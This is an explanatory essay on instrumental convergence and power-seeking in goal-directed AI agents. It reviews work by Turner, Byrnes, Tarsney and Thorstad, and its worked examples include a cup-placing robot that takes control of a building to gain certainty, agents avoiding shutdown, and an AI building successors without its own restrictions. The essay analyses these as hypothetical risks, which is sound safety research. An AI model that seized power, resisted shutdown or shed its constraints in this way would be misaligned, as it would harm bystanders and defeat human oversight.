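Alexander Turner, who has proved several theorems about power-seeking, compared three kinds of goals in a simple example. An agent watches an image of four pixels, all white at first, and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning that the image freezes and later choices have no effect. If it flips pixel 2 first, it stays in control. The table shows the number of possibilities that can follow each choice, on the assumption that a goal singles out one of these possibilities as best.

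| What the goal depends on | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Goals that favor surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action and every image | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | Half |
| Every image | 1 | 4⁴⁹, about 3 × 10²⁹ | Nearly all |
| The final image | 1 | 16 | 16 in 17 |

A goal in the top row can depend on which pixels a dead agent tries to flip, even though its attempts have no effect. Each goal that favors dying therefore has a counterpart that favors surviving, so instrumental convergence disappears. When goals depend only on the images, convergence is extremely strong, because only one history of images is possible after death.

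The bottom row describes target states. The state includes whether the agent is alive, so there are 17 possible targets, and all but the frozen image require the agent to survive. (Strictly, an agent that must flip a pixel at every step can reach only eight of the 16 living images, because 50 flips always leave an even number of black pixels. The share is then eight in nine. Letting the agent skip a step restores all 16.)

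The goals that critics call too narrow mostly favor survival here, while the most general goals show no such tendency, so a richer goal space isn't automatically more dangerous. But the result also depends on what information a state includes. If the final state includes a log of every pixel the agent chose, even after death, there are 4⁴⁹ possible final states whether the agent survives or dies, and goals of reaching a target state no longer favor survival.

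Chess programs show a similar effect. Beal and Smith gave a program random scores for positions, and it still played better when it searched further ahead. A position with more available moves leads to more random scores, so the best of them is likely to be higher. The program therefore tended to choose positions that gave it more moves, which is a good strategy in chess.

Turner later warned readers that the pixel comparison was correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that a reward function isn't a goal, because it mainly serves to adjust a network during training, and that real agents don't follow optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* therefore extended the work to other decision-makers, including ones that learn from their environment.

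The warning applies only partly to goal-conditioned agents. Their goal input affects what they do after training, whatever the reward was for. But an optimal policy would plan to avoid its own shutdown if shutdown threatened the goal, and a network that has learned to push a box hasn't necessarily learned to do that.

### Preferences about the future and other preferences

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from all other preferences. An agent with preferences purely over future states judges a plan by the state of the world after the plan is finished, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on what happens along the way. For example, an agent that wants people to end up in control could seize power now and hand it back in a century, but seizing power at all would go against a preference for people to remain in control.

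Byrnes argues that preferences about the distant future produce instrumental convergence. If an agent is skillfully working toward some state of the world ten years from now, an observer who doesn't know which state it wants can still predict that it will gather power. That prediction is much less reliable for an agent that cares only about the next five seconds.

Byrnes therefore sketched an agent that scores each plan on whether there will be lots of paperclips and whether people will remain in control. He hoped this would make the agent corrigible, meaning that it would let people shut it down or change its goals. Byrnes suggested that earlier work on corrigibility had struggled because it considered only preferences over future states. A commenter pointed out that three of the earlier papers had defined rewards or utilities over histories or individual steps, and Byrnes conceded the point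 about those papers.

Another commenter doubted that the distinction is sharp, because states contain records. If someone writes every event in a logbook, a preference about the past can become a preference about the book's future contents. Byrnes replied that an agent will tamper with the book if it can. If nobody can tamper with it, the agent in effect has a preference about history.

The logbook makes past events part of the current state, as memory did for the goal "A and then B". If the record is reliable, "people are in control, and the record shows that they always were" is a target state that rules out seizing power. The form of a goal therefore doesn't determine how dangerous it is.

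Byrnes returned to the subject in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), which argues that future AI will be very hard to align. The essay lists consequentialist preferences (preferences over future states) as one of three points on which Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. In the discussion of the essay, Byrnes argued that wanting the world to keep some property produces weaker instrumental convergence than wanting a result in the distant future.

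A commenter replied that such a preference is still consequentialist, because the agent chooses its actions for their consequences. The commenter also said that nobody thinks rational agents care only about the distant future. People spend money at theme parks, even though money is useful for almost any goal.

The same commenter worried that an AI that objects only to committing murder itself might build a successor without that objection, just as someone disgusted by insects might get another person to pick them up. An AI that wants more people to live has a reason to build successors that want this too. Another participant answered that an AI that valued integrity, and had instructions to pass this value on, would try to do so. The commenter agreed that this would be enough.

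How much risk an agent poses seems to depend more on what it wants to maintain than on whether its preference counts as consequentialist. If an agent wants people to keep control, seizing power defeats its goal. If it wants a lamp to stay on, it has a reason to stop anyone who might turn off either the lamp or the agent looking after it. The lamp goal is no safer if the agent cares about the lamp being on throughout a period and not just at the end.

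### Targets that an agent can finish with

A target state may seem safer than "as many paperclips as possible" because an agent can reach it and be done. Whether it will stop there depends on how the designer scores its plans. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a table and has three plans:

| Plan | Chance of success | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cup down | 0.99 | 1 |
| Put it down, check, and fix any mistake | 0.999 | 2 |
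| Take control of the building so nobody can interfere, then do the same | 0.9999 | 50 |

A robot that only maximizes its chance of success takes control of the building. Its target is modest, but it can always gain a little more certainty, and its goal gives no weight to harm to other people.

A stopping rule can change this, depending on its wording. An agent told to choose any plan with at least a 0.99 chance of success could pick any of the three, including the takeover. If it were told to choose the plan that takes the least effort among those meeting that threshold, it would pick the first.

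The designer could instead subtract a penalty for effort. At 0.001 per unit, the plans score 0.989, 0.997 and about 0.950, so the robot checks the cup and stops. But if the penalty is below about 0.00002 per unit, the takeover scores highest again. It also scores highest at 0.001 per unit if the robot becomes capable enough to take over with less than 0.9 units more effort than checking requires. An effort penalty is therefore least reliable for the most capable agents.

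Goal-conditioned agents often already value success less the later it comes, because of the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, spending 20 steps on a takeover multiplies the value of success by about 0.82. That loss far outweighs the benefit of raising the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.9999, but the delay would be worthwhile if the agent's chance without the takeover were only 0.5.

The risk a robot will accept to gain power also depends on how likely it is to succeed without it. Suppose a takeover would guarantee success if it worked, but leave the robot with no chance if it failed. A robot that already has a 99 percent chance of success will accept at most a 1 percent risk of the takeover failing, while a robot with a 10 percent chance will accept up to 90 percent. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) suggests bounded utilities as one way to make harmful trade-offs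 less attractive. A target-state goal already has bounded utility, since success is worth 1 and failure 0. The bound limits how much power can add when the target is easy to reach, but limits it much less when the target is hard to reach.

Designers can also penalize changes in an agent's power, meaning its ability to achieve other goals. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Turner described a method that does this using randomly generated goals. In one experiment, the agent can push a box into a corner, where the box gets permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer path to its target. The penalty gives the agent a reason to take the longer path. An agent with a target can therefore be made safer, but the added safety comes from the stopping rule or penalty.

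### When power-seeking is hard to predict

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one option lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the option with more power. If that option expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, even at some small risk.

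Real options usually involve trade-offs, and no ranking by power can then predict every choice. Tarsney proves this with an agent that can either rule out one outcome or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten possible outcomes, its best chance of a good result is:

| Goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is good, the rest are bad | 0.11 | 0.25 |
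| One outcome is bad, the rest are good | 1 | 0.92 |

An agent with a single target outcome prefers to make it more likely, while an agent with an outcome to avoid prefers to rule it out. We can't say which kind of power an agent will want without knowing which kind of goal it has.

If we know that an agent has a single target outcome, we can predict which option it is more likely to choose, even when every outcome is equally likely to be the target. We count how many outcomes each option makes more achievable, and the agent is more likely to choose the option with the higher count. A narrow class of goals can thus make power-seeking easier to predict.

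Tarsney adds that the results matter most for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Such power would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already good or they had a lot to lose by seeking it. In a world where many agents limit each other's power, convergence may be much less useful for predicting what agents do. An agent can also sometimes gain power without taking it from others. For example, if everyone in a group will accept any pizza topping that anyone suggests, each person has complete power over the pizza.

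### From useful power to catastrophe

Even if power would help an agent, the agent might not seize it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

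Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad. This objection has less force against a simple goal-conditioned agent, which may have nothing to weigh against its target. The target "the box is in the corner", for instance, leaves out the people in the room. Thorstad discusses an earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which an agent strips resources from any region it doesn't care about whenever this helps it elsewhere. It seems that an optimal agent with such a target would do the same if it needed the resources.

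A language model given a goal may also apply values that the goal doesn't mention. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o said it would not give everyone tumors to speed up the research, because its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is some evidence that the model understands limits that the request leaves unstated, though one conversation doesn't show how it would act with real power.

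Thorstad also objects to predicting behavior by counting states. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. In the pixel example, a dead agent might choose among 100 pictures of sheep. Then 100 of the 116 possible targets would give the agent a reason to die. If the counting argument is sound, designers can solve the problem by offering agents Dreamland. But if agents would see the sheep pictures as much the same, counting states is not a good guide to their behavior.

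This is a strong objection to using the count as a probability. However, Dreamland wouldn't protect anyone from an agent whose target lay outside it. For example, if a robot has to put a cup on a table, 100 pictures of sheep won't help it do that.

Thorstad's last objection is that the theorems count goals an agent could have had if someone had shuffled its values. It is not just luck that someone who helps an old lady across the street doesn't value robbery, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Turner has likewise noted that most shuffled versions of a practical objective, such as winning at football, are too arbitrary to be plausible.

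Goal-conditioned agents weaken this objection in one respect, because a user can swap one target for another. But the user chooses which target the agent pursues, so we still can't use the number of possible targets to estimate how likely a dangerous one is.

### What target-state agents contribute to the risk argument

Target-state agents could support the claim that a capable agent may have a goal that ignores people's interests and makes power useful. The experiments show that agents can competently pursue pointless targets. The theorems and the cup example explain why a much more capable agent might want power to reach a difficult target, or to become more certain of reaching an easy one. This is enough to challenge the idea that intelligence alone makes an agent safe, without needing paperclip maximizers or elaborate goals about history.

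The experiments don't show that catastrophe is likely, and they don't test whether an agent would resist shutdown to protect its target. A forecast would need evidence about which goals developers will choose, which goals training will actually produce, and how often the resulting agents would judge a takeover worthwhile. It would also have to account for stopping rules and penalties, since two agents with the same target can behave very differently if only one has a reason to stop.
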